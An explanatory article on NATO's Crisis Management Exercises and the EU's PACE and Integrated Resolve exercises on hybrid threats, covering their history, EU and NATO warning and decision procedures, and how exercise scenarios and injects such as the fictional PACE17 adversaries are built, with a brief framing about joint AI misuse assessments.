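# NATO and EU Crisis Management Exercises on Hybrid Threats, and Their Use in Designing Joint AI Assessments

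## What the exercises are and how the two series began

NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European countries, and the European Union both run regular exercises in which officials rehearse handling an international crisis. NATO's series, the Crisis Management Exercise (CMX), began in 1992. The EU's series, now called Integrated Resolve, grew out of a 2016 agreement between the two organisations to hold Parallel and Coordinated Exercises (PACE), which are separate exercises with linked events and contact between the two staffs. The players are mostly civil servants, diplomats and staff officers. They practise warning one another, agreeing on what has happened, and getting their governments to decide in time.

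Both series now rehearse crises in which cyberattacks, false news and physical disruption happen at the same time. This makes them useful outside defence ministries. An attacker could use a single AI system to help with both a computer intrusion and the false stories that follow it, so anyone testing the system for such misuse needs a way to have specialists in both fields work on one scenario. NATO and the EU have faced a similar problem with their own officials since 2017.

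### Hybrid threats

A hybrid threat is a combination of hostile acts, such as cyberattack, disinformation and sabotage, used together for a political aim, often short of open war. The attacker may be a state or a non-state group, and the means may be military or non-military, according to the definition in *EU Hybrid Exercise 2018* (2018) from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. Lists of such acts change over time. The EEAS's *EU launches exercise to test crisis management mechanisms* (2017) lists disinformation on social media, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, hacking followed by leaks, and terrorism. In March 2026, EU governments condemned sabotage and election interference alongside cyberattacks and information manipulation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council adopts conclusions on advancing the EU's capacity to counter hybrid threats*.

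An invented case shows why the combination matters. On a Monday morning, malware locks a fuel terminal's computers, and tankers cannot unload. That night, somebody cuts the signal cables on the railway that carries the terminal's fuel to a neighbouring country. By Tuesday noon, a forged government memo about rationing is circulating in both countries, and drivers are queuing at filling stations that had plenty of fuel an hour before. Police in the first country think the malware is extortion, the railway company across the border suspects metal thieves, and the two governments' press offices are busy with the rumour. Each reading is reasonable, but if every office acts only on its own, nobody responds to the incidents as a single campaign.

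Attribution, which means deciding and saying who was behind a hostile act, is harder still, and the EU built that difficulty into its first hybrid exercise. The scenario in the Council of the EU's *Exercise Instructions (EXINST) for the EU PACE17 Parallel and Coordinated Exercise* (2017) has cyberattacks hitting infrastructure in many member states while social media stories claim that the EU cannot cope. The players do not know whether criminals, a state, terrorists or some mixture are responsible.

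### Command-post exercises and their relatives

NATO classifies military exercises into three types. A live exercise involves actual forces. Livingstone (2026), in *European troops set to train in Poland for postwar Ukraine deployment*, described one that Britain and France planned to lead outside both the NATO and EU series, in which 2,800 troops from 11 nations would spend two weeks practising how to move, protect and supply a force. A command-post exercise involves only headquarters, meaning commanders, their staffs and the communications between them. An exercise study includes map exercises, war games and discussion groups.

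A table-top exercise fits that last category. Participants read a scenario and talk through what they would do. NATO ENSEC COE (2026), an energy security centre, reports that 49 people met to plan a table-top exercise scheduled for November 2026 in Vilnius. They reviewed the draft scenario and its fictional events so that participants would have something feasible and relevant to discuss.

In a command-post exercise, players have to carry out steps that they would only describe in a tabletop discussion. Instead of saying "we would inform the ministry", an official has to write the message, find a system cleared to carry it, and wait for someone at the ministry to read it. This can reveal delays and missing contacts that players might overlook in a discussion.

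Command-post exercises can test military plans as well as political decision-making. In May 2026 NATO's military headquarters finished a computer-assisted command-post exercise that lasted about a week and a half. Ukrinform's *NATO concludes Steadfast Deterrence 2026 exercise in Europe* (2026) reported it as a test of the alliance's military plans. CMX takes the same form but rehearses "consultation and decision-making procedures" (NATO, 2025) and involves no deployed forces. The EU series is more mixed. Its 2018 edition combined a crisis exercise with the planning of an EU operation, and its 2022 edition included a live military part in Greece.

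### Players, directors and events

The EU's 2017 instructions, a limited-circulation document that the monitoring group Statewatch has put online, describe in unusual detail how the exercise works. The officials being tested, called the training audience, play their own jobs and respond to the fictional crisis. Their superiors pick them, and they work from the places and through the channels they would use in a real crisis. The Council of the EU strongly recommended choosing people who had not helped to plan the exercise, since a planner would already know what was coming.

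The directing staff (DISTAFF in the documents) runs the exercise, feeds in events and plays everyone who is not taking part. If a player needs information from an absent government or international organisation, the directing staff makes up the reply. In 2017 the Council, the Commission and the EEAS supplied a joint directing staff.

An inject is a fictional event or message that the directing staff gives the players at a planned moment. In PACE17, each inject had a number and a release date, and was marked "EXERCISE" three times at the top and again at the bottom so that nobody would mistake it for real news. A storyline is a chain of injects that together test one set of procedures. For the fuel terminal, the chain might begin with an operator's report of frozen screens, followed by a journalist's question about shortages and then a neighbouring government's request for help. PACE17 had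 two EU storylines, one about a cyberattack and the other about oil shipping companies.

Planners call the start of play STARTEX and the end ENDEX. Before the start, players usually have a lead-in period in which they learn of background events and watch the fictional situation worsen. Real emergencies take priority throughout. In 2017 only the EU's foreign policy chief, who had scheduled the exercise, could end it early, although the senior officials conducting it could suspend play.

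Under the 2017 instructions, evaluators were to judge procedures and processes, not individuals. Players were to concentrate more on activating the crisis machinery and dealing with other institutions than on solving the fictional crisis. An exercise could therefore be useful even if the players failed to catch the fictional attackers.

### Who takes part

Member governments in their capitals, NATO headquarters in Brussels, and the alliance's two strategic commands take part in CMX. The governments decide what their countries will accept. Their representatives at headquarters meet in the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main decision-making body, supported by NATO's international staff. The Joint Warfare Centre, a NATO training body in Norway, identifies the commands as Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs operations, and Allied Command Transformation, which develops forces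 and training for the future. NATO's Secretary General leads the exercise, according to the Hungarian Ministry of Defence's *Budapest Hosts Initial Planning Conference of NATO's Next Crisis Management Exercise* (2025).

"Capital" covers far more than a defence ministry. For CMX25, the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence (2025) listed the ministries of foreign affairs, defence, the interior, transport, health and energy, along with intelligence services, police, border guards and a health emergency centre. Lithuania's National Crisis Management Centre coordinated them. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Collective defence exercise 'CMX2019' tests the top government officials and decision-making procedures* (2019) lists the president, the speaker of parliament and the prime minister among the participants. It is harder to know whether other capitals send people of that rank, because governments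 choose what to announce.

On the EU side the work falls to these bodies:

- The **Council of the EU** brings together the member governments. Its ambassadors and military representatives discuss responses in committee, and its secretariat supports the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), the arrangements for coordinating a crisis at political level.
- The **European Commission**, the EU's executive, brings in the departments responsible for such matters as energy, health, home affairs, digital networks and civil protection.
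- The **External Action Service** conducts EU diplomacy and houses the intelligence analysts and military staff who assess what is going on.
- **Member states** contribute their capitals and their votes in Council committees.
- **EU agencies** supply specialist knowledge. The cybersecurity agency, for one, organises its own large exercise, which in June 2026 drew around 5,000 experts into a simulated attack on rail and shipping networks, as Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks* (2026) reported.

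The 2017 list also includes CERT-EU, the computer emergency team that protects the EU institutions. Member states do not take part automatically, and 20 joined the hybrid phase of the 2022 exercise. EU staff also take part in CMX through exchanges with their NATO counterparts.

### From CMX to PACE

CMX began long before it was linked to the EU series. NATO counted the 2025 edition as the 24th since 1992, an average of less than one a year, although its 2017 announcement called the exercise annual. The scenarios have shifted towards threats to NATO members themselves. The 2015 exercise, according to the Lithuania Tribune, dealt with a crisis between two non-NATO states far from alliance territory. The 2019 scenario involved Articles 4 and 5 of NATO's founding treaty, according to the Croatian Ministry of Defence's *Crisis Management Exercise 2019* (2019). Article 4 provides for consultation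 when an ally feels threatened, and Article 5 for collective defence after an armed attack. Lithuania's defence ministry described the 2019 setting as hybrid.

The link with the EU came from a summit in Warsaw on 8 July 2016, where the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission and the Secretary General of NATO signed a joint declaration that called for closer coordination on exercises, "including on hybrid". A common set of proposals for carrying out the declaration followed on 6 December 2016. According to NATO's published text, the proposals included a pilot project of parallel and coordinated exercises, led by NATO in 2017 and the EU in 2018. Each organisation would set its own aims, and the one not leading would borrow elements from the other's exercise.

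People involved in EU-NATO cooperation knew this was a compromise. According to NATO's record of a panel at the Munich Security Conference in February 2018, one speaker argued, "If we cannot do it jointly, let's do them one after another."

The first attempt, which began on 28 September 2017, was also the EU's first exercise of its crisis response to cyber and hybrid threats. One of its aims was to test the EU Playbook, the protocol for countering hybrid threats that the EU had issued the year before. The EEAS's public notice gave 4 October as the end date, but under the internal instructions, EU staff continued playing alongside NATO until 11 October, the last day of CMX17.

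The EU took its turn to lead in November 2018 with an exercise called EU HEX-ML 18 (PACE). "HEX-ML" stands for "hybrid exercise, multi-layer", and "PACE" refers to the arrangement with NATO. Agence Europe's *Civil-military crisis management exercise launched on Monday* (2018) quotes the EEAS as saying that the EU had never before led a crisis exercise of this scale.

| Exercise | Dates | Lead organisation |
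|---|---|---|
| CMX17 | 4–11 October 2017 | NATO |
| PACE17 | 28 September–11 October 2017 | EU, with NATO leading the pair |
| EU HEX-ML 18 (PACE) | 5–23 November 2018 | EU |
| CMX 2019 | 9–15 May 2019 | NATO |
| Integrated Resolve 2022 | From 19 September 2022; hybrid phase 14–18 November | EU |
| CMX 2023 | 9–15 March 2023 | NATO |
| Integrated Resolve 2024 | 2024; exact dates unconfirmed | EU |
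| CMX25 | 13–18 March 2025 | NATO |
| Integrated Resolve 2026 | 19 October–20 November 2026 | EU |

The table has no entries between 2019 and 2022. In December 2017 the two organisations had agreed to draw up a PACE plan for 2019 and 2020, and CMX 2019 went ahead with EU participation. The UK Defence Journal's *NATO exercise schedule* listed a CMX21, but it seems never to have taken place. NATO's *Crisis Management Exercise 2019* (2019) calls that year's edition the 22nd, and a notice carried by Seawaves (2023) calls the March 2023 edition the 23rd, which leaves no room for another in between. The pandemic is the obvious possible cause. NATO held only 88 of the 113 exercises it had scheduled for 2020 and acknowledged that COVID-19 had led it to change or cancel some, according to the fact sheet in the Hoover Institution's *Key NATO and Allied exercises in 2021* (2021). But that sheet concerns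 military exercises in general, so the link to CMX21 is a guess.

The EU series resumed in 2022 under its present name. The title of the Austrian Parliament's *Military Advice on EU Integrated Resolve 2022 (PACE) Exercise Specifications (EXSPEC)* (2022) includes both the new name, Integrated Resolve, and the old one, PACE. According to the Council of the EU, European Commission and EEAS's *Hybrid threats* (2022), the member states' ambassadors held a debate and activated the IPCR during the hybrid phase. This time NATO's exercise, held in the same week, was PACE 2022, a table-top exercise smaller than a full CMX. NATO's *Eighth progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* (2023) describes the PACE plan for 2022 and 2023 as complete.

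The latest edition's connection to NATO is less explicit. *EU crisis exercise simulates 'hybrid threats' across borders* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Council announced an exercise simulating a hybrid crisis inside and outside the EU and promised coordination with "international partners", but the article mentions neither NATO nor PACE. The exercise's name and predecessors suggest that it belongs to the parallel series.

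NATO is preparing another CMX or has already held it. More than 150 planners met in Budapest from 11 to 13 November 2025 to settle the exercise's main objectives. The Hungarian Ministry of Defence gave no date for the exercise, and the date remains unconfirmed.

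## The warning and decision procedures being rehearsed

Suppose that early one morning, in a country that belongs to both the EU and NATO, the software that runs a container port stops working. Cranes stand idle and lorries back up to the motorway. Within two hours, thousands of people have shared a post claiming that a container is leaking poison gas and that the government is hiding it. A port in a neighbouring country then has login problems. The operators cannot tell whether the cause is a software fault or an attack, and nobody knows who started the rumour.

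The case is invented, but CMX and the EU exercises rehearse this kind of warning. Before ministers can decide, officials have to recognise that the events may be connected, find the right crisis system and persuade someone with the necessary authority to activate it.

### From the port to the Hybrid Fusion Cell

The first response is national. The port operator calls the police and the country's computer security incident response team, the transport ministry starts diverting ships, and a government press office tries to answer the rumour. The EU learns of a possible hybrid threat when one of these authorities, or an EU official who has noticed a pattern, reports it.

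Intelligence on a hybrid threat should reach the EU Hybrid Fusion Cell, a group of analysts in INTCEN, the EEAS's intelligence centre. The cell became the focal point for intelligence on hybrid threats under the European Commission's *EU operational protocol for countering hybrid threats* (2016), better known as the EU Playbook. It receives classified and public information from member states, Commission departments, EU agencies and the EU's delegations abroad, and works with CERT-EU on cyberattacks. National intelligence services send finished assessments written by their own analysts. According to the Council of the EU's PACE17 instructions, EU analysts combine these with material from the EEAS and the Commission, and the results go to all member states.

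The cell produces an assessment. For the port, its analysts might report that the same stolen password opened both ports' systems, that the accounts spreading the gas story had pushed similar stories before, and that a coordinated campaign is possible. The cell sends routine reports to a network of contact points in the EU institutions and national governments. When a report is urgent, INTCEN's director alerts senior officials, who prepare recommendations for political leaders.

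That step is a handoff from analysts to officials, who have to turn an assessment of a "possible campaign" into "we recommend activation". PACE17 tested this handoff directly, since one of its objectives was to use the Fusion Cell to trigger an EU response.

The cell's view depends on what governments choose to share. Contributions to its annual review of hybrid trends are voluntary, according to the European Commission's *EU Protocol for countering hybrid threats* (2023), the revised Playbook. Governments seem willing to take part, since the European Commission's *Eighth progress report on the implementation of the 2016 Joint framework* (2024) reports that every member state contributed to the review covering 2023. However, contributing to an annual review is easier than contributing to an urgent warning, such as one about a port that stopped working that morning.

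### Three crisis systems in Brussels

Senior officials who receive the warning can use three systems, one each in the EEAS, the Commission and the Council of the EU, and each institution activates its own.

| System | Level | Who can activate it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEAS Crisis Response Mechanism | No public levels | Not specified in either Playbook | Crisis meetings of senior managers |
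| ARGUS (Commission) | Phase I | The most affected Commission department | Information sharing |
| ARGUS (Commission) | Phase II | The Commission President | A committee that coordinates all departments concerned |
| IPCR (Council of the EU) | Monitoring | The Council secretariat, with the presidency's agreement | A web page for existing reports |
| IPCR (Council of the EU) | Information sharing | The presidency, or the Council secretariat, Commission and EEAS together after consulting it | New analytical reports |
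| IPCR (Council of the EU) | Full activation | The presidency | Crisis meetings that draft proposals for EU action |

The EEAS mechanism deals with crises that occur outside the EU or have an external element and could affect European security, such as a suspected foreign attack on a port. It uses the Fusion Cell's assessment and reports from EU delegations, and senior managers from the EEAS, the Commission and the Council secretariat can meet to compare what they know. In PACE17, planners expected this mechanism to start first and to do most of the interpreting of events. They wrote the cyberattack storyline to strain it, and the storyline about oil shipping companies to bring in the other two systems.

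ARGUS is the Commission's alert network and its procedure for managing a large crisis. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 December 2005 amending its internal Rules of Procedure* (2006), participating departments keep someone on standby and share information in real time. In Phase I, the department most affected takes the lead. In the port scenario, that might be the transport department, which would collect news of diverted ships while colleagues added what they knew about the malware or the rumour.

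Only the Commission President can activate Phase II, either in response to an alert or at another commissioner's request. The President takes political responsibility for the response or assigns it to a commissioner, and a Crisis Coordination Committee of the departments concerned then works out options. The committee cannot bypass the Commission's ordinary decision-making procedures. Past uses of Phase II include the Fukushima disaster, COVID-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that one blocked port would stay in Phase I. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080 establishing the Rules of Procedure of the Commission* (2024), which rewrote the Commission's internal procedures in December 2024, keeps the ARGUS provisions in force only until a separate decision replaces them.

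The Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC) handles requests for practical help around the clock and can mobilise equipment and teams from other countries. The port's government could ask it for generators, or for specialists to check the containers for gas. Lithuania asked the centre for help in 2021, when Belarus was steering migrants towards the EU's border, and 20 countries responded with offers that included tents, beds and heating systems. The centre also supports ARGUS Phase I and serves as the contact point for IPCR, so its duty officers are among the few people who deal with both the Commission's system and the Council's.

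IPCR brings the case to governments. The country holding the Council's rotating six-month presidency runs it under rules in the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* (2018). A monitoring page lets governments and EU institutions share existing reports. In information-sharing mode, the Commission and the EEAS produce joint analyses on what the presidency wants to know. The presidency may also call a roundtable, an informal crisis meeting, to identify missing information and judge whether full activation is necessary.

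With full activation, the roundtable starts preparing decisions. The presidency chooses who attends, but it must invite the Commission and the EEAS. It can also invite affected countries, outside experts and international organisations. Participants draft proposals for the Council of the EU, and the member states' ambassadors oversee the process. For the port, a proposal might combine a public statement, help with repairs and a request to prepare sanctions. Ministers would still have to agree, and sanctions require unanimity.

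Any member state can ask the presidency to activate IPCR. A government can also force full activation by invoking the solidarity clause, a treaty provision for mutual help after a terrorist attack or a disaster. Information sharing is easier to start because officials of the three institutions can agree on it themselves, in consultation with the presidency. The Cypriot presidency chose that mode for a hantavirus outbreak in 2026, although the risk to the public was low (The Brussels Times, *EU crisis protocol activated for hantavirus outbreak despite low public risk*). A port outage accompanied by a rumour could therefore qualify for information sharing without being a catastrophe.

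The closest precedent for a hybrid case is the run-up to the European elections of June 2024. The Belgian presidency activated information sharing on foreign interference that April and scaled it back to monitoring after the vote, according to the Council of the EU's *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)*. Other activations have lasted much longer, and the one for migration has been in full mode since November 2015. In the first half of 2026, Cyprus called an emergency meeting on Iran under an activation dating from the start of the Gaza war, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Emergency activation of EU's IPCR mechanism for Iran following Cyprus Presidency request*. A new event can therefore reach the roundtable without a new activation if it resembles a crisis for which the IPCR is already active.

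ARGUS and the IPCR escalate at different times. In early 2022, after cyberattacks on Ukrainian government websites, the Commission opened ARGUS Phase I to share daily information on hacking and information manipulation. The Commission President activated Phase II on 22 February, two days before the invasion. Full IPCR activation followed on 27 February.

### What the Playbook prescribes

The 2016 Playbook gave nobody new powers. It set out how officials should use the existing systems when the threat is hybrid, and whom they should contact at each of three levels:

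- At the **technical level** are the duty centres and secretariats that gather and check information, including the ERCC, the EU Situation Room and the staff who run ARGUS and IPCR.
- At the **operational level** are the chair of the ambassadors' committee and the top civil servants of the Commission and the EEAS, who turn the information into recommendations.
- At the **political strategic level** are the presidents of the European Council and the Commission, the EU's foreign policy chief, and a leader or minister from the country holding the Council presidency.

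Attackers often try to stay below the level of harm that would set off an emergency response, so the EU may have to act while events still look minor. The Playbook's most distinctive instruction is that, before a crisis, senior officials at the operational level can recommend a light start, such as an IPCR monitoring page or ARGUS Phase I. If a major attack follows, they contact one another about full activation, and the Fusion Cell supports whichever department is writing the joint analysis.

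The Commission and the EEAS revised the Playbook in April 2023. They renamed the technical level "operational" and the old operational level "strategic", although most of the posts stayed the same. "Operational" can therefore mean different things in exercise papers from before and after the revision. An "operational" official in PACE17 could be the Commission's Secretary-General, while in later papers the word may refer to a duty officer.

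The revision also made the Fusion Cell an official point of entry. It gave a defined role to the Council working party on hybrid threats, set up in 2019. The working party's secretariat is the Council's contact for a detected campaign, while the IPCR secretariat is the contact for a crisis. In the port case, this means officials can report a suspicion before there is an emergency. The revision also tied the procedures to the EU Hybrid Toolbox, a 2022 framework for combining diplomatic, economic, civil and military responses, and added guidance on public communication and on learning from each crisis.

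The European Commission cited lessons from the PACE exercises as one reason for the revision, but did not link any change to a specific exercise. The claim is plausible, since PACE17 tested the first version, but nobody outside the institutions can check which problems the players found.

### Separate channels for cyberattacks and disinformation

While the general crisis systems cover the port as a whole, specialists are already working on parts of it. National computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) compare technical evidence through the CSIRTs network. EU-CyCLONe, a network of the national authorities that manage cyber crises, sits above it and turns technical findings into information political leaders can use, such as an estimate of how many ports are vulnerable and how long repairs will take.

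The country holding the Council presidency chairs EU-CyCLONe, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides its secretariat. The Commission normally attends as an observer but may become an active member when a large incident threatens important services, according to ENISA's *EU CyCLONe*.

The cyber channel has written thresholds, which the general systems mostly lack. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), an incident is "large-scale" if it overwhelms one member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two. It becomes a cyber crisis if it escalates until the single market cannot function properly, or if it creates serious risks to public safety in several countries or across the EU. The incident at the two ports might count as large-scale if both had stopped working. If the second port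 had only a few failed logins, the incident probably would not qualify, and the national teams would continue to cooperate voluntarily.

The gas rumour would go to the Rapid Alert System, which the EEAS runs so that governments and EU institutions can warn one another about disinformation. The revised Playbook lists the system among its early-warning tools but gives it no activation levels like those of ARGUS or IPCR. Its users would look at the accounts spreading the story, the languages they post in and any links to earlier campaigns. They might not know that the cyber specialists had found a stolen password, even if the first post about gas appeared minutes after the intruder used it.

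The two lines of work are supposed to be combined in the Fusion Cell, which can compare intelligence on both, and again in IPCR. The IPCR rules require the joint analyses to cover every affected sector and bring the different sides of a crisis together. Once governments have activated IPCR, they also coordinate the political response to the cyber incident there, while EU-CyCLONe and the technical teams keep working and report to it. National crisis authorities should collect what their country's cyber authorities know and send it to Brussels.

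All of these meeting points are at fairly senior levels. At lower levels, specialists have mostly met about elections. The Commission has held joint sessions for national election officials, users of the Rapid Alert System and a cybersecurity cooperation group. In November 2023, it also ran a table-top exercise on a cyberattack against the European elections, with cyber and electoral experts from 25 member states. Both groups of specialists expect trouble at an election and know the date in advance, so they can arrange to meet beforehand, which they can't do for a sudden port failure.

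EU governments are still trying to improve these connections. The EU's preparedness strategy includes a Crisis Hub to better connect existing structures, according to a summary on ReliefWeb. Ireland, which holds the presidency in the second half of 2026, has promised to make the cyber arrangements work with the wider crisis response, according to the European Centre of Excellence for Civilian Crisis Management's *Ireland EU Presidency 2026*.

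### The same morning at NATO

NATO would hear about the port by another route, and much less of its procedure is public. The affected government decides what its delegation in Brussels tells the other allies. Its intelligence services can also send an assessment to NATO's Joint Intelligence and Security Division, which cooperates with the EU's Fusion Cell. NATO has its own hybrid playbook, which it has not published. The PACE exercises of 2017 and 2018 were meant to test both this playbook and the EU's.

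In outline, NATO's crisis process runs from warning and assessment to choosing a response, then to planning, action and an eventual return to normal. The North Atlantic Council makes the decisions. The allies' ambassadors meet there at least once a week, and at short notice in a crisis, with the Secretary General in the chair. The Council decides by consensus, which means that there is no vote and a decision stands only if no ally blocks it.

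Much of this happens in writing. Under the silence procedure, the Secretary General circulates a draft with a deadline, and the text takes effect if nobody objects in time. An ambassador who doubts that the port outage was an attack has until the deadline to get instructions from home. The foreign ministry may need to ask the interior ministry, which may be waiting for its own cyber agency. National governments practise these consultations during CMX.

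The North Atlantic Council can approve crisis response measures, which are actions that the allies have prepared in advance and listed in a manual. They cover areas such as intelligence gathering, the readiness of forces, the protection of important sites and civil preparedness. This saves the ambassadors from designing a response from scratch, but national governments must still carry out much of the work. The manual is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which measures would suit a port outage. The abbreviation "CRM" can also be confusing, because in the Council of the EU's PACE17 instructions it means the EEAS's Crisis Response Mechanism in the main text and "Crisis Response Measures" in the glossary.

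The government could also invoke Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which requires allies to consult whenever any one of them believes that an ally's territory, political independence or security is under threat. The talks need not lead to action. Poland invoked the article in September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace. A government that wants less publicity can raise the matter at an ordinary meeting.

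Article 5 requires an armed attack. The allies treat such an attack on one of them as an attack on all, but each government chooses how to help, taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". NATO leaders declared in 2016 that a hybrid attack could lead the North Atlantic Council to invoke Article 5. In 2021, they added that a series of serious cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. They have not defined the threshold and decide case by case. An attack that idled cranes and spread a false story about gas, but hurt nobody, would almost certainly fall short.

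Uncertainty about the attacker can delay a decision even after a far more serious attack. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, the allies agreed that Article 5 would apply if the attacks had been directed from abroad. On 2 October, after American officials had presented their evidence, the allies confirmed that it applied.

### Where a case can stall

The port report could stall because no office accepts responsibility for the problem. If the outage is a criminal's extortion attempt, it falls mainly to national police and cyber authorities. If a foreign state is responsible, the EEAS has a much stronger claim to lead. Officials therefore need to know something about the attacker before they can decide who should investigate. Inside the Commission, the transport, digital and home affairs departments could each reasonably think another was more affected.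 Under the 2016 Playbook, the most relevant department leads the joint analyses, based on the crisis's "centre of gravity", but a hybrid attack may not have an obvious one. NATO allies have held since 2016 that the targeted country is primarily responsible for responding, so NATO does little until that country's government makes a request.

Thresholds create a different problem, because specialists usually apply them to one kind of harm at a time. The outage may be too small to count as a large-scale cyber incident, and the rumour may look like dozens of others that week. Both judgements can be correct even if the two events together deserve attention. IPCR's definition of a crisis could cover the combination, since "political significance" can be sufficient, but someone has to connect the events and then ask the presidency to activate IPCR. Any worried ally can similarly request consultations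 under Article 4, but its government may hesitate to alarm the public or other allies over what could turn out to be a faulty software update.

Attribution can stall a response at the last stage. EU and NATO analysts can compare evidence, and governments can coordinate what they say, but each state decides for itself whom it holds responsible. Its best evidence may come from a secret source. The IPCR rules do not oblige a member state to share information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and officials can send the most sensitive material only over approved secure systems. A government may therefore be certain who attacked its port but unable to convince the others. Sanctions require a named culprit, but repairs, warnings to other ports and a public denial of the gas story can go ahead without one.

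## Building a scenario that joins cyberattack, disinformation and physical disruption

An exercise can show where a warning gets held up only if the fictional crisis gives the right offices a reason to act. Planners therefore start with the procedure they want to test and work back to an event that should trigger it. Suppose they want to see whether the EU institutions can agree to start information sharing under the IPCR. Officials would need an assessment that several incidents are linked, and analysts could write it only if someone reported evidence from more than one field. So the planners have to invent at least two incidents in different fields that share some detail.

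### From the objective to the event list

The EU has long designed its exercises around the objectives that planners select, as set out in its exercise concept (available on EU Monitor). Tanel Sepp, an Estonian defence official, was blunter about a 2017 exercise for EU defence ministers. He said the organisers would simulate cyberattacks on EU military structures and "escalate the situation until activity on the EU level is expected" (ERR News, *Estonia to hold cyber exercise for EU defense ministers next week*, 2017).

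NATO's *Collective Training and Exercise* (2023), a directive for its military headquarters, describes exercise planning in much more detail. It does not govern CMX, whose planning rules are not public, but CMX planning probably follows a similar sequence. Planners first agree who is responsible and how ambitious the exercise can be. They then write a specification, develop the scenario in modules, and run the exercise. A complex exercise can take up to 24 months. Commanders should limit new training requirements during planning and refuse them once play has begun, because late additions put the exercise at risk.

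The finished events go into a master list, usually called the MEL/MIL, which the PACE17 glossary expands as a main event list and a main inject list. An event happens in the fictional world, such as a port losing its computers, and injects are the messages through which players learn about it. One event may need several injects. Their order matters because a clue may get lost if it arrives before the analysts have started work, and is useless if it arrives after the decision.

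Players should not see the list. *BUL 25 Exercise Instructions* (EADRCC, 2025), from NATO's disaster response centre, restricted the list for a 2025 civil emergency exercise in Bulgaria to directing staff who needed to know. The planners wanted events that would meet the objectives, challenge the teams and test coordination.

### What an inject contains

In the format that the Council of the EU set for PACE17, each inject carried a number, a release date, "EXERCISE" markings, the text of the event and the simulated originator, if there was one.

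How much weight a message deserves can depend on its originator. The
statement "The intruders appear to work for a foreign government" carries different weight depending on whether it comes from a national intelligence service or a company that sells security software. Planners can therefore make attribution harder by changing the originator and keeping the wording the same.

The directing staff sent each inject over the network that would normally carry such information. Labels distinguished fictional events from messages that steered the exercise, and "NO PLAY" was reserved for genuine orders to suspend or end it. Players had to copy the directing staff on every official message they sent electronically, both to keep a record and to let the staff see whether an office had passed a clue on or kept it.

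A cyber inject for this audience can describe effects and leave out technique, because an ambassador needs to know that the ships cannot load and that the cause is disputed, but not how the malware works. In the Bundestag's *Beteiligung an Cyberübungen der EU und der NATO im Jahr 2018* (2018), a reply to parliamentary questions, the German government distinguished strategic exercises such as CMX and PACE from technical ones such as Locked Shields, in which specialists defend computer networks. It explained that the scenario matters a great deal in a strategic exercise and that cyber content is only a small part.

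### Five suspects

The PACE17 scenario used the real map of Europe and real EU assets but fictional adversaries. The planners gave the players five suspects, each of which made attribution difficult in a different way.

FROTERRE is a fictional "quasi-democratic" country with growing military strength, advanced offensive cyber capabilities and interests opposed to those of the EU. Its government controls hackers, activists and the national media. An investigator might trace an intrusion to one group and still be unable to show that the government had ordered it. Western countries often accuse FROTERRE, usually without confirmation, so players could blame it out of habit. Opposition members of the German parliament took FROTERRE to represent Russia.

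**NEXSTA**, the Newborn Extremist State, is a global terrorist group that wants a worldwide caliphate. It has an obvious motive but only rudimentary cyber skills. The planners added that it was interested in hiring hackers, so players could not rule it out just because the attack was sophisticated.

The anti-globalisation movement, **AGG**, spreads propaganda on social media and organises riots disguised as demonstrations. It accuses EU countries of increasing their military presence in the Mediterranean. According to some of the fictional intelligence, it receives money from FROTERRE and other hostile countries, and cryptocurrency from anonymous donors. Even if it does, those countries may not control it, because a movement can accept a government's money and still choose its own targets, or hold views it would have held anyway.

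The remaining suspects are hacking groups. "APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, meaning skilled intruders who pursue a target over a long period. APT MANTICORE WOLF has recently become much better at attacking military structures, which raises the question of who helped it. APT CHIMERA WOLF specialises in industrial espionage, particularly in the oil sector, so its work could pass for ordinary commercial crime. Some private security companies in the scenario think both groups' interests align with FROTERRE's. This is weak evidence that FROTERRE directs them, because they could share its interests while acting independently.

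The suspects also match the subjects of the two EU storylines, since one hacking group targets military structures and the other targets oil. The match looks deliberate, although the planners did not say so in the instructions.

All five are hostile, however, and none of the explanations offered to players is an accident. The instructions do not raise the possibility that some incidents are software faults or coincidences, though real duty officers see plenty of both. A scenario without innocent events can test whether officials miss a real campaign, but not whether they see one where none exists.

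### The ministers' game and the time jump

Before the main exercise, the planners needed political guidance for the players to work from. They took it from EU CYBRID 2017, a table-top exercise that Estonia ran for EU defence ministers in Tallinn on 7 September 2017.

CYBRID was a closed 90-minute session in which mock news videos kept the ministers up to date (Emmott, 2017, *Cyber alert*). In the scenario, hackers sabotaged the EU's naval mission in the Mediterranean while a social media campaign discredited the operation and tried to provoke protests. According to Defense One's *‘Cyber Defense Is Very Much About Political Decisions’* (2017), the scenario grew from a minor cyber incident into a communications blockade that stopped the naval operation. This is the clearest published example from the 2017 exercises of a single plot that combines cyberattack, disinformation and physical disruption.

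In the Bundestag's *Cyberübungen der EU und der NATO und ihr mögliches Überschreiten der Schwelle* (2017), the German government reported that most of the cyber operations planned for the exercise stayed below the threshold of an armed attack, but that they rose to it at two points. The European Defence Agency (2017), which helped organise the exercise, listed its three subjects as situational awareness, crisis response and strategic communication.

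PACE17 then continued the story through what the planners called a time jump. They kept the outcome of the ministers' meeting fixed, and the directing staff fed it into the scenario just before the main exercise started on 28 September. Three weeks had passed in real time, but in the story the officials were taking over from the ministers. A week later, planners used a similar handover to turn the results of the EU's play into new events for NATO's players.

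The device saves ministers a lot of time. They will not sit through a week-long exercise, but staff need to practise acting on ministers' wishes, which an hour and a half in Tallinn could supply. One weakness is that ministers could not answer questions or change their minds once staff found that something would not work. Another is that the instructions allowed the planners to modify the guidance "if needed", presumably to keep to the planned scenario, so the players may not have received exactly what the ministers decided.

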